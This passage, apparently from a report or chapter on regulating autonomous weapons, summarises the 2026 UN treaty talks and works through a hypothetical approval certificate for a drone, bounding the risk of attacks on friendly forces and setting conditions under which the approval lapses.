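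### The treaty talks

International talks on autonomous weapons have produced a text but no binding rules. The talks are held under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. According to a United Nations transcript, the group of government experts adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026. The report contains elements for an instrument but leaves the instrument's legal status open. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that 128 countries agreed on the text, which defines lethal autonomous weapons.

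The treaty's review conference ended on November 21 without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, although 163 states had backed a resolution in October calling for negotiations. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (News, 2026) reports that the experts have two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", but the International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity.

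Existing law already applies to autonomous weapons. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) lists the law's main requirements: armed forces must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A drone that attacked its own side's tanks in an empty field would violate none of these. A treaty against unpredictable weapons might indirectly reduce fratricide, but in the meantime each armed force has to set its own limit on it.

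### A certificate for the drone

An authority could set that limit under the existing American directive, because the officials who sign an approval can make it as specific as they want. Suppose they are deciding whether to approve the drone, equipped with the release circuit and 20-minute shutdown timer described earlier, for attacks inside a box that friendly units have orders to stay out of.

The remaining risk comes mostly from friendly units that enter the box by mistake. Let s be the chance that a platoon of five vehicles does so during a mission, e the chance that the network attacks any one friendly vehicle it meets, and f the chance that the circuit or timer fails. If we pessimistically assume that every such failure leads to an attack on a friendly vehicle, then

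R ≤ 5es + f

Testers can measure each part separately. If the network makes six errors in 600 encounters with friendly vehicles, they have evidence that e is below 2 per cent, so the risk to a stray platoon is at most 10 per cent. If no platoon enters the box in 333 exercises, s is below 0.9 per cent. If the circuit and timer pass 30,000 automated bench tests, f is below 1 in 10,000. The total is

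R ≤ 5 × 0.02 × 0.009 + 0.0001 = 0.001

This just meets ε. Each of the three limits has 95 per cent confidence, so the confidence that all three hold is at least 85 per cent, and more trials would raise it. If the officials assumed that the network would attack every stray platoon, they would need about 3,333 clean exercises instead of 333. A moderately reliable network is therefore valuable behind a good guard, even though its error rate is far too high for it to work alone.

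The calculation requires e to apply in the conditions where platoons actually get lost. If units stray mainly in fog, testers have to measure the network's errors in fog. The certificate might then contain these entries:

| Entry | What the certificate states |
| --- | --- |
| Software | The exact compressed network, identified by a digital fingerprint, with its camera and computer |
| Operating envelope | Daylight, dry open country, visible friendly markings, at most 20 minutes from launch |
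| Friend and foe | About 50 hostile vehicles, at least 45 of them inside the box; friendly units ordered to stay out, with no more than one platoon of five likely to stray in |
| Failure rate | An attack on a friendly vehicle in at most one mission in 1,000, with at least 85 per cent confidence |
| Performance | At least 36 hostile vehicles destroyed in an average mission |
| Interlocks | A release circuit tied to the box and a shutdown timer, both independent of the network |

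The entry on friend and foe protects performance as well as safety. The original drone destroyed 40 of the 50 hostile vehicles. If five are outside the box, the new one destroys about 36, which is just within δ. If more hostile vehicles are close to friendly troops, the certificate doesn't cover the mission, and commanders need a different weapon or a different decision about risk.

Any change to the network, camera or computer would void the certificate. So would a new type of friendly vehicle or new paint, because the 600 encounters didn't include them. The envelope matters because if mud, for example, raised the network's error rate to 9 per cent, the risk to a stray platoon could reach 45 per cent and R could reach about 0.004, four times the limit. The certificate should also lapse if an intact drone is captured by the enemy, who could then search its network for weaknesses. It should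 lapse too if false satellite signals could shift the drone's position by more than the safety margin at the edge of the box.

The force also needs a rule for what happens after an attack on its own side. Even a drone that exactly meets the limit will average one such attack in 1,000 missions, so voiding the certificate after a single attack would probably ground an acceptable weapon. But the attack may be the first sign of a fault that every copy has. The force could suspend flights after the first attack until investigators had ruled out a shared cause, and void the certificate if there were three such attacks within 1,000 missions. A drone exactly at the limit would reach three about 8 per cent of the time, and one with five times that attack rate about 88 per cent of the time.
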